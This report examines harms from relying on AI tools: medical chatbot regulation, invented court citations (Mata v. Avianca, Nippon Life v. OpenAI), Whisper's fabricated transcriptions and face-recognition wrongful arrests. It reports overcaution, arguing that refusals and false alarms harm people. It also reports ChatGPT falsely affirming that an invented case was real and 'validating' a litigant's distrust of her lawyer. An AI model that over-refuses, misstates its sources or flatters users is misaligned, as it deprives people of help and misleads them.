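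In August 2026, the FDA asked for views on generative AI. Its paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes itself as a basis for discussion and not a change of policy. It proposes judging risk on two scales. The first is how much the software does, from giving information without directing anyone to acting on its own. The second is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares these scales with the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971.

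The bromide case would be hard to place on these scales. A list of substances that can replace chloride contains no instructions, so it would rank low on the first scale. Relying on it had severe consequences, but only because the man intended to eat what he bought. A general-purpose chatbot may lack the information to tell which kind of question it is answering unless it asks.

Some of the FDA's ideas for testing would address the gap that Bean and colleagues found. The agency would first compare a device's performance with standard tests of clinical knowledge and safety, then confirm it in more realistic conditions, possibly including conversations with people trained to act as patients. A model that did well alone but poorly with the public might pass the first stage and fail the second.

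But the paper does not settle which products would face these tests. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA paper does not clarify whether a given AI function is a device, and says formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA also wants the manufacturer of a finished device to evaluate it, even when the device relies on another company's general-purpose model. A firm that built a symptom checker on an OpenAI model could therefore have to test it thoroughly, while a person who typed the same symptoms into ChatGPT would not have the protection of that testing.

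The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Healthcare groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of medical devices that use generative AI because they believe makers are best equipped to evaluate them, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wants the FDA to leave out software that does not meet the legal definition of a device. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he would like more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.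 Under his proposal, companies would gain little from a carefully worded disclaimer.

### What a refusal would cost

Many people who ask ChatGPT medical questions have nowhere better to ask. OpenAI cites an estimate by the consultancy Chartis that 46 percent of rural American hospitals lose money and more than 400 are vulnerable to closure. OpenAI could keep people within its stated purpose by having ChatGPT refuse medical questions, but someone who lives an hour from a doctor, or can't afford one, might then use a search engine or guess.

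In its statistics on access, the company reports that seven in ten health conversations in the United States take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. But those nine hours are less than 40 percent of the day, so more than 60 percent of conversations would fall outside them even if people asked at random times. The figure still suggests fairly heavy use in the evenings, since most people are asleep for part of the other fifteen hours.

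OpenAI also reports more than 580,000 healthcare messages a week from "hospital deserts", places more than a 30-minute drive from a general hospital. But the state-by-state counts in the same document, labelled as covering one month, add up to about 555,000. One of the two time periods is probably mislabelled, and the weekly figure could be about four times too high. Either figure indicates demand, but these counts don't measure whether the answers helped.

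The evidence of benefit consists mostly of individual stories that OpenAI selected. In another of these, Rich Kaplan, a Seattle patient with a rare clotting disease, used ChatGPT to compile studies for an appeal against his insurer, which had refused to pay for a treatment his clinician recommended. He won the appeal. Such cases show that a chatbot can help, but not how often it does. Participants in the study by Bean and colleagues gained nothing measurable from having a model to consult, which is a reason for doubt.

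Refusals can also harm people, but incident databases are unlikely to record that harm. If ChatGPT had declined to discuss Santoso's mother and she had stayed at home and gone blind, her family would probably have blamed the illness, and no journalist would have written about a chatbot. The case of the man who ate bromide was recorded as an incident because a chatbot had answered him. A chatbot maker that tried only to reduce its recorded incidents would therefore refuse too much.

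Excessive caution does similar harm. GPT-5.4's errors on the psychiatric messages suggest that a chatbot might send someone with a mild problem to the emergency room. That person could lose a day's pay and face a large bill, and after a few false alarms they may also stop believing correct warnings.

A maker has options between refusing and answering everything. It could train the model to ask what a substance is for before suggesting a replacement, to give a specific warning when a plausible use would be dangerous, and to explain which symptoms would make a problem urgent. Users would still get answers to legitimate questions, without having to know where the model's intended purpose ends. The maker would need to test these behaviors with ordinary people, because someone who is ill can wrongly answer a question that seems clear to an engineer.

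## Lawyers and self-represented litigants who file invented citations

A patient's conversation with a chatbot usually stays private, but a lawyer who relies on a chatbot for precedents puts its answer in a court file. If the precedents don't exist, a judge may write a decision about how they got into the filing and who should have caught them. Courts have published more than two thousand such decisions, so invented citations are among the best-documented results of trusting AI too much.

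### How a model invents a court decision

A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next. Legal citations suit this method because they have a rigid form: two party names, a volume number, an abbreviated series title, a page, a court and a year. A model can learn that form from its training text far more easily than the details of millions of decisions. Unless its developer connects it to a collection of real cases, it cannot check whether a case it has cited exists.

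Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, a decision ChatGPT invented, shows how convincing a fake case can look. ChatGPT gave it a citation to a real volume of the Federal Reporter, at a page that belongs to another case, and a docket number from a third. It named three real judges as the panel, although one of them sat on a different court. The text was much less convincing. It began with a claim over one passenger's death, then turned to a different passenger who had been refused boarding, and it cited several more cases that don't exist.

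### Mata v. Avianca

A New York federal court received the Varghese citation in 2023, in Roberto Mata's lawsuit against the airline Avianca. Mata alleged that a metal serving cart hit his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed precedents to show that a bankruptcy had paused the deadline.

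As Judge P. Kevin Castel recounts in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Schwartz had practised for about 30 years, by his own account only in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He had heard of ChatGPT from the press and his family, and assumed it was "like a super search engine". He asked it to argue that the deadline was paused, then to provide cases, and then more cases, and Castel writes that "the chatbot complied by making them up".

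Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on 1 March after reading it for style. Two weeks later, Avianca told the court that it could not find most of the cited cases, but the lawyers did not withdraw them. In April the court ordered LoDuca to produce copies, and he got extra time by falsely claiming to be on holiday. He then filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written.

By that point Schwartz had looked for the Varghese case and failed to find it, possibly before the first filing. He had also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real. It said yes, and that he could find the case on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main commercial legal databases. Schwartz gave the court inconsistent accounts of when and why he asked this. He did not admit where the cases came from until 25 May.

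Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty and held the law firm jointly responsible. He found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, through "conscious avoidance" and false and misleading statements. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, and wrote that the record would look quite different if the lawyers had admitted what they had done in March or April. He therefore sanctioned them mainly for what they did once they had reason to doubt the cases. Schwartz probably began as a benign user who relied too much on an unfamiliar tool, but he was no longer one by late April.

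### What the Charlotin database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began compiling cases of invented citations in court filings in April 2025. He had identified 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported that the cases came from 35 countries in June, when the total was about 1,600. About two thirds of the cases are American, partly because American court records are easier to search.

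Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the database's 1,492 American entries in October 2026. People representing themselves accounted for 885 (59 percent) and lawyers for 587 (39 percent). The few others involved people such as expert witnesses and judges. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, found nearly the same proportions in 2025 and in the first seven months of 2026.

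Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a case if a court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on invented material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although Charlotin makes some exceptions where AI use was alleged but never confirmed. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. The total includes warnings as well as fines, so it is not a count of sanctions.

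The database leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed or that a judge noticed but didn't write about. Readers also can't calculate an error rate from it, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI. That number is probably large. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two studies in which software flagged AI writing in over 18 percent of filings by people without lawyers.

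Charlotin's count fell from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By 23 November he had logged only 117 for the fourth quarter, but that quarter was little more than half over and recent decisions may take time to reach him. He attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools. Some of it may be due to errors going undetected, since a false quotation from a real case is harder to catch than a case that does not exist. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law.

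The most serious gap for studying misuse is in the field for the AI tool. A lawyer who used a legal research product was using it for its intended purpose, but one who used a general chatbot may not have been. Of the 587 entries for American lawyers, 466 give the tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified", so a coder can't tell which kind the lawyer used. About 57 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers.

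### Fines for lawyers, warnings for the public

American courts tend to fine lawyers who cite invented cases and warn people who represent themselves. Two federal courts did this on 20 May 2025. In Bauche v. Commissioner, the Tax Court found that a taxpayer without a lawyer had cited nonexistent cases. It imposed no sanction but warned that it might if the taxpayer did it again. In Versant Funding v. Teras, a Florida judge fined two lawyers $1,000 and $500 over one invented case. He also ordered them to pay the other side's costs of dealing with it and to take a course on AI ethics. He found no bad faith. One lawyer had never used AI for legal work before, and the other had signed the filing without checking it.

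Two days earlier, an Israeli court had been stricter with a member of the public named Ehrlich, who wanted an order letting him speak at a conference partly about the dangers of AI. He disclosed that he had used AI to write his request, and asked the court to treat any "technical" error as a good-faith mistake. The court refused. It held that precedents are not a technical matter, and that everyone who addresses the court must check that the precedents they cite exist, "whether represented or unrepresented alike". It dismissed his request and ordered him to pay 500 shekels (about $140).

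At least 24 people representing themselves in the United States had received monetary sanctions by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*. That is under 8 percent of the 308 entries for such people from 2025 alone. Among lawyers, 158 of the 587 entries, or 27 percent, list a sum of money. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different dates and the lawyers' sums include fee awards, but the gap is wide. The largest award against someone without a lawyer exceeded $66,000. Charlotin told Bloomberg that invented citations are often only one factor in these sanctions and that many of those involved are "vexatious litigants", so the amounts are a poor guide to how courts regard the citations.

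Courts also vary in how they treat lawyers. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each in Lnu v. Blanche and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court wrote that lesser sanctions might have been warranted if they had disclosed the AI use and apologised when they first corrected the filing. According to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*, the Seventh Circuit merely told a lawyer to "exercise care and diligence", over a dissent in favour of sanctions.

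In Langham's figures, courts imposed monetary sanctions in 97 of 524 American cases (19 percent) in 2025 and in 58 of 668 (9 percent) in 2026 up to late July. These figures don't clearly support the ongoing crackdown she describes, though more sanctions may follow in the recent cases.

### Responsibility without misuse

Courts can hold a lawyer responsible without deciding whether anyone misused the AI tool. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a person who presents a paper to the court certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law, or in a serious argument for changing it. The person must have made "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". An invented decision is not existing law, so the court only has to ask what the signer did to check. The tool's intended purpose and the model's error rate matter little to that question.

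In Garner v. Kadince, decided in Utah in May 2025, an appeals court held lawyers responsible for a filing they didn't know involved AI. An unlicensed law clerk had used ChatGPT to prepare it. The court found no malice but ordered the lawyers to pay the other side's fees, refund their client and give $1,000 to a legal charity. Their fault was failing to read the cases they cited, since they could hardly have misused a tool they didn't know anyone had used.

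The text of Rule 11 covers lay litigants too, since it applies to "an attorney or unrepresented party". But their circumstances are different, which affects what counts as a reasonable inquiry. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) cites decisions in which courts recognised that people without lawyers lack access to commercial databases and are often unaware that AI can fabricate cases. Lawyers' duty to check also comes partly from their training, their licence and the clients who pay for their judgement, none of which applies to someone disputing their own tax bill.

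The harm to others is the same, though, because an opponent wastes as many hours searching for a fake case whether a lawyer or a lay person filed it. A lay person can also do some checking. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for this from the Free Law Project, a nonprofit. It seems fair to expect anyone who knows that chatbots invent cases to look each one up. Penalising a lay person for misjudging whether a real case supports an argument would be much harsher, because that judgement takes legal skill. The usual American practice of warning first and sanctioning later fits this distinction fairly well, because after the warning the person can no longer claim not to have known.

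People may not realise that they are using a chatbot. In November 2026, two High Court judges in England criticised a senior prosecutor, Ravinder Dhillon, for relying on a case that did not exist. The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI response generated during an internet search, according to its report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). Schwartz mistook ChatGPT for a search engine in 2023, and his mistake is easier to repeat now that search engines put AI answers among their results.

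### Tools sold for legal research

Makers of specialised legal tools would find it harder to blame users for going outside the intended purpose. In Flowz Digital v. Caroline Dalal, a California case from May 2025, lawyers who had used Lexis+ AI, a LexisNexis research product, told the court that the company marketed it as providing "hallucination-free legal citations". The court still imposed a monetary sanction and referred the matter to the bar.

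Such products usually search a legal database first and have the model write its answer from the results. This reduces invention, but the model can still misread a decision or add to it. Magesh and colleagues found in 2025 that these legal research systems hallucinated 17 to 33 percent of the time, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. Newer versions may well hallucinate less. In United States v. Farris (April 2026), where a lawyer had used Westlaw's CoCounsel, the Sixth Circuit warned that the risk remains even with tools from "trusted legal technology providers".

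The lawyers in Flowz Digital used Lexis+ AI for the purpose LexisNexis advertised. They may have relied on it too much, but LexisNexis encouraged them to do so in its advertising. A court can reasonably hold the lawyers responsible for what they signed without deciding whether LexisNexis should be accountable to them for its marketing.

For general chatbots, the question is whether their makers have encouraged people to see them as lawyers. Nippon Life (2026), an insurer's complaint against OpenAI, notes that ChatGPT scored 297 on the Uniform Bar Examination, enough to pass. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that lay litigants confuse a model's performance on legal tests with the ability to do a lawyer's job. The argument is plausible, but the fake citations it points to show only that people trusted the output, not that they trusted it because of test scores.

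### Walters v. OpenAI

In a defamation case in May 2025, an American court considered how much a chatbot maker's warnings count. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link he supplied. After more requests, it produced a summary containing an invented accusation of embezzlement against Mark Walters, a radio host. Riehl found out within about 90 minutes that the accusation was invented and never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI.

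The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on three grounds, which Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) summarises. The one most relevant to misuse was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl had seen OpenAI's repeated disclaimers, knew from experience that ChatGPT made mistakes, and had received specific warnings in the conversation. One warning, according to the think tank AEI, was that ChatGPT had no information about the period in which the complaint was filed. The court also found that Walters had not proved the necessary fault by OpenAI and could not recover damages.

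Disclaimers therefore helped OpenAI, but the court weighed them together with what this user knew. By contrast, many lay litigants may never have seen a chatbot invent anything and can't recognise a suspicious docket number. When Schwartz asked about Varghese, he got reassurance rather than a warning. The ruling concerned what a reader would understand a statement to mean. So it doesn't settle whether OpenAI was careless in designing ChatGPT, or whether a general disclaimer would defeat a claim by someone who believed the output and lost a case because of it.

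### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in Chicago on 4 March 2026. It had paid Graciela Dela Torre to settle a disability claim in January 2024, and she had agreed never to pursue it again. A year later she asked her lawyer to reopen it, and he told her she couldn't. According to Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, ChatGPT "validated her distrust" and she fired him. AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life Insurance Sues OpenAI for Practicing Law Without a License* reports that, after a court refused to reopen the case, she used ChatGPT to draft a new complaint and 44 further filings, several of which cited nonexistent cases.

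Nippon accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, abusing the legal process and inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. The invented citations are a small part of its complaint. Even if every cited case had been real, Nippon would still have paid lawyers to answer dozens of filings about a dispute it had already settled.

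In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit. According to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al*, it argued that Nippon should direct its complaint at individuals who misuse ChatGPT to file faulty motions. But OpenAI also told the court that Dela Torre "was entitled to use ChatGPT as a tool" to represent herself, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*. The two positions are compatible only if "misuse" refers to what she filed, not to asking a chatbot for legal help. This definition is much narrower than use outside the intended purpose.

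Nippon points out that the clause against tailored advice in OpenAI's terms dates only from 29 October 2025, and alleges that the earlier terms did not prohibit legal drafting, research or advice. OpenAI may dispute this if it regards the new wording as a clearer version of an older restriction. If Nippon is right, Dela Torre's use was permitted at first but broke the terms by the end, although the use itself had not changed.

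Nippon's case has weaknesses. To prove that OpenAI induced a breach of contract, it must show that the company knew about the settlement and acted intentionally. Dela Torre may have told ChatGPT about the settlement, but it is doubtful that this means the company knew. Kalish adds that Nippon relied on an older law written for unlicensed individuals, although a 1917 Illinois law against corporations providing legal services seems the obvious fit. The case was pending in October 2026, and the court has apparently not ruled on the motion since.

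Dela Torre's experience may not be unusual. *The New Pro Se* (2026) found that complaints flagged as AI-written did worse in court than other complaints by people without lawyers, despite looking more polished. It suggests that chatbots may make weak claims feel justified by agreeing with litigants. If so, a chatbot's maker could prevent more harm by training it to explain when a case is over than by perfecting its citations.

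### Whose failure the record shows

People who use Charlotin's database describe the same entries in very different terms. An online law casebook's page, *AI Hallucination Cases Database*, introduces it as a record of courts sanctioning lawyers for "the misuse of AI". Langham sees a "lack of professionalism". Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whom Willison quotes, calls it a scandal that AI tools have "betrayed" so many people without lawyers. Charlotin told Robert that hallucinations are "mostly a technical issue".

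These descriptions can all be accurate because the harm requires two failures: the model invents a citation, and the user doesn't check it. Li and colleagues recognised this by coding such filings as both hallucination and improper use. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a model invents a case in 10 of every 100 filings it helps to write, and that half of the 10 users don't check. Five fake citations then reach the court. Perfect checking would prevent all five, and so would a model that never invented cases, so dividing the harm into a user's share and a model's share would be arbitrary.

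Court decisions are still likely to make the user's part more visible than the developer's. A judge deciding on sanctions has authority over the people who signed the filing, while the company that made the model is usually not a party and nobody asks it for evidence. Castel could question Schwartz under oath about what he had believed, but had no reason to question OpenAI about why ChatGPT's output had affirmed that Varghese was a real case. A database built from such decisions will describe in detail what users failed to do but, as the tool field shows, will often lack the name of the product.

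## Organisations that deploy a tool against its documentation

When a hospital or a police department uses a tool beyond its documented limits, the consequences fall on a patient or a suspect who did not choose the tool and may never learn that anyone used it. A person who asks a chatbot about a salt substitute or a lost lawsuit, by contrast, usually bears most of the consequences. Institutions also have fewer excuses than private users, because they employ people who can read the documentation, test the tool and write rules for it. Medical software companies have used Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, beyond its documented limits, and American police have done the same with face recognition.

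### Model cards and the out-of-scope field

Developers often state a model's limits in a model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model come with one, a record of one or two pages on who made the model, what it is for, how the developers tested it and how well it works for different groups of people. They argued that organisations choosing a model had no way to learn about its systematic errors before deploying it.

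The section on intended use has a field for out-of-scope uses, where the developer lists technology that people might confuse with the model and "related contexts that users could try to apply the model to". In one example, the developer restricts a model to black-and-white images and refers readers to its classifier for colour images. The field is therefore close to a list of foreseeable misuses, and a good entry includes an alternative.

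A model card is easier to miss than the warning labels on food and toys that inspired Mitchell and colleagues. A parent sees the label on a toy's box, but a model card stays on the developer's web page while another company builds the model into a product with a different name. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people affected by a model could use its card to pursue remedies. To do that, a patient would first have to find out which model the hospital's software contains.

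Developers can define a model's uses as broadly or narrowly as they like, and a model card alone doesn't bind anyone who downloads the model. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), a study of 32,000 model cards, found that the cards had a moderate effect on downloads. This is some evidence that cards influence which models people choose, but not that people stay within the stated limits.

### Whisper in medical transcription

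OpenAI released Whisper in September 2022. OpenAI's *Model Card* lists transcribing and translating speech as the intended uses. It strongly recommends that users test the model in their own setting before deploying it, and advises against use in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts", where inaccuracy can lead to seriously flawed outcomes.

Medical companies built products on Whisper anyway. An Associated Press investigation found that about 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems in the United States were using Nabla's Whisper-based transcription tool (summarised in IT Brew, 2024). The agency also described a "rush by medical centers" to use such tools for patients' consultations (Fortune, 2024).

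It is debatable whether this was out of scope. Nabla could argue that transcribing a consultation is transcribing speech, which is what Whisper is for, and that the doctor makes the decisions. But the next doctor may prescribe based on the notes, so a consultation seems a fair example of the settings OpenAI had in mind. Microsoft's catalogue entry for *openai-whisper-large* contains a milder warning, to use the model "with caution in high-risk domains". A hospital that had read only that entry could reasonably think careful medical use was acceptable.

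### How often Whisper invented text

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured one reason for the warning. They used recorded interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut nearly 40 hours of speech into 13,140 segments averaging 10 seconds and ran them through Whisper in April and May 2023.

The text Whisper invented tended to change from one run to the next, while its transcription of real speech stayed much the same. The researchers therefore looked for segments where the transcripts from two runs differed and contained more words than the speaker had said, then checked these by hand. They confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4 percent. This is probably an undercount, because the method misses any invented text that came out the same both times.

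Koenecke and colleagues judged 38 percent of the transcripts in which Whisper invented text to be harmful. These transcripts described violence, made up names, relationships or health conditions, or imitated an authority such as a broadcaster. In one recording, a speaker retelling a story about a boy and an umbrella trailed off, and Whisper added several sentences, including one about a "terror knife" and a number of killings. The researchers judged only the words, so "harmful" means that the text could hurt someone if it reached a record.

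Across the two runs, 312 of the 26,280 transcripts contained inventions, or 1.2 percent, but the risk accumulates over a consultation. If a 15-minute consultation consists of 90 segments of 10 seconds, each with the same independent risk, the chance of at least one invention is about 66 percent, and the chance of at least one harmful invention is about 33 percent. This estimate is rough because the recordings were interviews, not medical visits. It helps explain why a researcher quoted by Fortune found inventions in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings, which are much longer than 10 seconds.

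Pauses in speech seem to be part of the reason Whisper invents text. It did so in 1.7 percent of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2 percent of those from the control group, and the recordings of people with aphasia contained far more time without speech. Koenecke and colleagues expect the same problem for very elderly people and others whose speech is halting. A hospital is likely to have many such patients, so Whisper may do worse there than its average accuracy suggests.

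Koenecke and colleagues also ran the 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, and found no comparable inventions. The test favoured the other services, because the researchers had picked the segments on which Whisper failed. Still, it suggests that a medical company in early 2024 had alternatives without this fault.

### What has changed since 2023

All of these rates are out of date. OpenAI updated Whisper in late November 2023, and when Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 segments in December, only 12 still produced invented text. Chance can't explain the drop, because the same segments had produced invented text in more than four fifths of the earlier runs. Around the same time, Whisper gained a setting that skips silence at the start of a recording.

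Later researchers have focused on audio that contains no speech, where the correct transcript is blank. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which Whisper large-v3, a later version, produced text for 40.3 percent of such recordings. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured a rate of 86.88 percent for the same version on a different test set. They reduced it to 27.33 percent by adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran, which made the model slightly less accurate on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports reducing these false transcripts by more than 80 percent with no loss of accuracy on speech.

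These figures can't be compared with the 1.4 percent, because a consultation is mostly speech. But they do show that engineers outside OpenAI have found substantial fixes. This supports the view of William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, who told the Associated Press that the problem "seems solvable if the company is willing to prioritize it" (quoted in Healthcare IT News' *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*). A hospital benefits only if its supplier installs one of these fixes.

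Newer speech models from other developers also invent text, a problem that Koenecke and colleagues wrote appeared to be specific to OpenAI. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested several of these models on recordings of noise, and Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and Funasr-ASR each wrote text for 25 to 30 percent of the files. The paper's own model did so for 4.5 percent. Whisper also remains in wide use. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes that developers have trained other models on its transcripts, so its faults can spread to products that do not mention it.

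There is less evidence about current medical products. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, found that six commercial services all made more errors with speakers who had aphasia, but it used transcripts collected in October 2023, before OpenAI's update. Measuring the current error rate in medical transcription would require recordings of real consultations and the versions that hospitals now run.

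### Who could have enforced OpenAI's warning

OpenAI had written the limit on its model's use, and Nabla could have read it on a public page. A hospital that bought Nabla's tool would have had to ask which model it used and then look up the model card. Patients were the least likely to know about the limit, even though they had the most to lose from a false note.

OpenAI gave up most of its power to enforce the warning when it released Whisper under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use the model for almost any purpose. It can't see who runs a downloaded copy or switch it off. It had more control over customers who paid to use Whisper through its API, since it could have asked what they were using it for or closed their accounts.

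OpenAI earns nothing directly from a downloaded copy of Whisper, so it did not profit from every medical use. Other companies had more to gain. Nabla sold a medical product, and Microsoft and Oracle offered Whisper on their cloud platforms. NVIDIA describes its version as "ready for commercial use" and states that anyone who downloads a model assumes the risk of harm from its output. Each company that passed on the model also passed on the risk, without having to include OpenAI's advice in its original form.

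Nabla was probably in the best position to prevent harm, because it chose the medical purpose and could have tested Whisper on consultations, as the model card recommends. It is fair to call Nabla's decision out-of-scope use, but that doesn't excuse OpenAI for a fault it could reduce. The doctors used the product for the purpose Nabla sold it for, so "user misuse" would be the wrong label for what they did.

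### Why a face match is only a lead

Face recognition software converts a photograph into numbers and compares them with those for a large set of stored photographs, such as driving licence photos or mugshots. It returns the most similar faces. Police use it to identify people in security footage.

Most of the faces that facial recognition software returns from a large search belong to innocent people. Suppose, with invented figures, that detectives search 10 million photographs with software that wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. They should expect about 10 false matches. If the software also finds the culprit, there are 11 matches, and on this evidence alone each person has a 1 in 11 chance of being the culprit. If the culprit isn't in the collection, all of the matches are wrong.

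Under the Orlando police policy quoted by Right On Crime, officers may treat a facial recognition result only as an investigative lead, not as a positive identification or as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. A model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) likewise states that the process "does not by itself establish probable cause". T.K. Waters, the sheriff in Jacksonville, Florida, told a reporter that if an officer offered him a match as probable cause, "I would probably kick you out of my office" (Biometric Update). Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) note that the results also come with official disclaimers to this effect.

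Officers can appear to follow the rule while defeating its purpose. They may put the matched person's photograph in a line-up, where a witness picks it out. The witness's choice adds little evidence, because the software selected that person for looking like the culprit and the others in the line-up usually resemble the culprit less. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to line-ups of this kind. In Orlando, police put a decades-old mugshot of Beau Burgess in a line-up and a hotel employee identified him. The state attorney later dropped the case. The officers may have believed that the line-up was the independent check their policy required.

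### The arrests of Robert Williams and Kimberlee Williams

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020. According to the ACLU's *The Untold Number of People Implicated in Crimes They Didn't Commit*, a search had found similarities between grainy footage of a theft and his driving licence photo. Free Press reports that police phoned him at work and told him to turn himself in, then handcuffed him in his driveway in front of his wife and two young daughters. They held him for 30 hours.

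The ACLU sued on his behalf in 2021, and the city settled in 2024. According to Humanoid Liability, a website about injuries involving AI and robots, the city paid $300,000. The term that matters more for future cases bars Detroit officers from requesting an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo line-up. The older rule was weak because it accepted a line-up as enough support for a match.

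Yu and Wessler describe another case, that of Kimberlee Williams, which shows how a warning can disappear. In December 2019 and January 2020, someone impersonated customers at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. An investigator at the bank sent a picture of the suspect to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face recognition search and replied with the name and photograph of Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma who had never been to Maryland.

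The bank's investigator told police in Montgomery County that "facial recognition software" had identified Williams, but not who had run the search or how. For the other two counties, the investigator wrote only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the Montgomery County case. This wording presented a lead as a recognition and used one investigation to support another. Police in those two counties could hardly apply a rule about face recognition if they didn't know that anyone had used it.

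The detectives compared the photographs themselves and thought the two women looked alike. They did not follow up a name on a fraudulent cheque or check whether Williams could have been in Maryland, though her social media posts placed her in Oklahoma. According to Yu and Wessler, the detectives also did not tell the court about the face recognition when they applied for warrants.

In June 2021, Williams went with her daughter to deliver food to a military base in Oklahoma. Guards checked her identification, found the warrants and detained her. She spent six months in jails in Oklahoma and Maryland and lost her job. After prosecutors dropped the last charges in December, the jail released her with no phone or money, halfway across the country from her home.

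This account comes from her lawyers, and the police may dispute parts of it. If it is accurate, the detectives probably began as benign users who trusted a match too much. Withholding the source of the identification from a judge is harder to excuse, as was the conduct of the lawyers in Mata v. Avianca once they had reason to doubt the cases they had cited.

### How many cases are known

By April 2026, Yu and Wessler could name 14 people whom American police had wrongly arrested after relying on false matches. At least two more cases have become public since, bringing the total to at least 16 by early December 2026. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes a 38-year-old man in Jacksonville whom she calls Nick. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) covers Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police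 arrested for cheque fraud in 2024.

No official body counts these arrests, and unofficial counts differ. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine documented cases as of March 2026, while the ACLU knew of seven in 2024. The higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that arrests became more frequent, because a case can take years to come to light. Kimberlee Williams was arrested in 2021, but her case became widely known only in 2026. The counts also miss cases in which police don't disclose the face recognition search.

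The number of searches is even less certain. The ACLU estimated that at least a quarter of the country's 18,000 law enforcement agencies had access to a face recognition system. In Detroit, which publishes figures, police ran 100 searches in 2023, according to Biometric Update. One of these led them to arrest Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had nothing to do with. A hundred searches are too few to give a reliable rate, but one known wrongful arrest among them makes it hard to believe that the national total is close to 16.

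### AI failure or police misuse

The people who classify these arrests disagree about what went wrong. Hoffmann counted at least eleven entries in the AI Incident Database for wrongful arrests "caused by faulty facial recognition technology" and used them as examples of AI failure. She assumed that people had followed the developers' instructions, but that assumption is probably wrong, because in most of these arrests police treated a facial recognition match as more than a lead.

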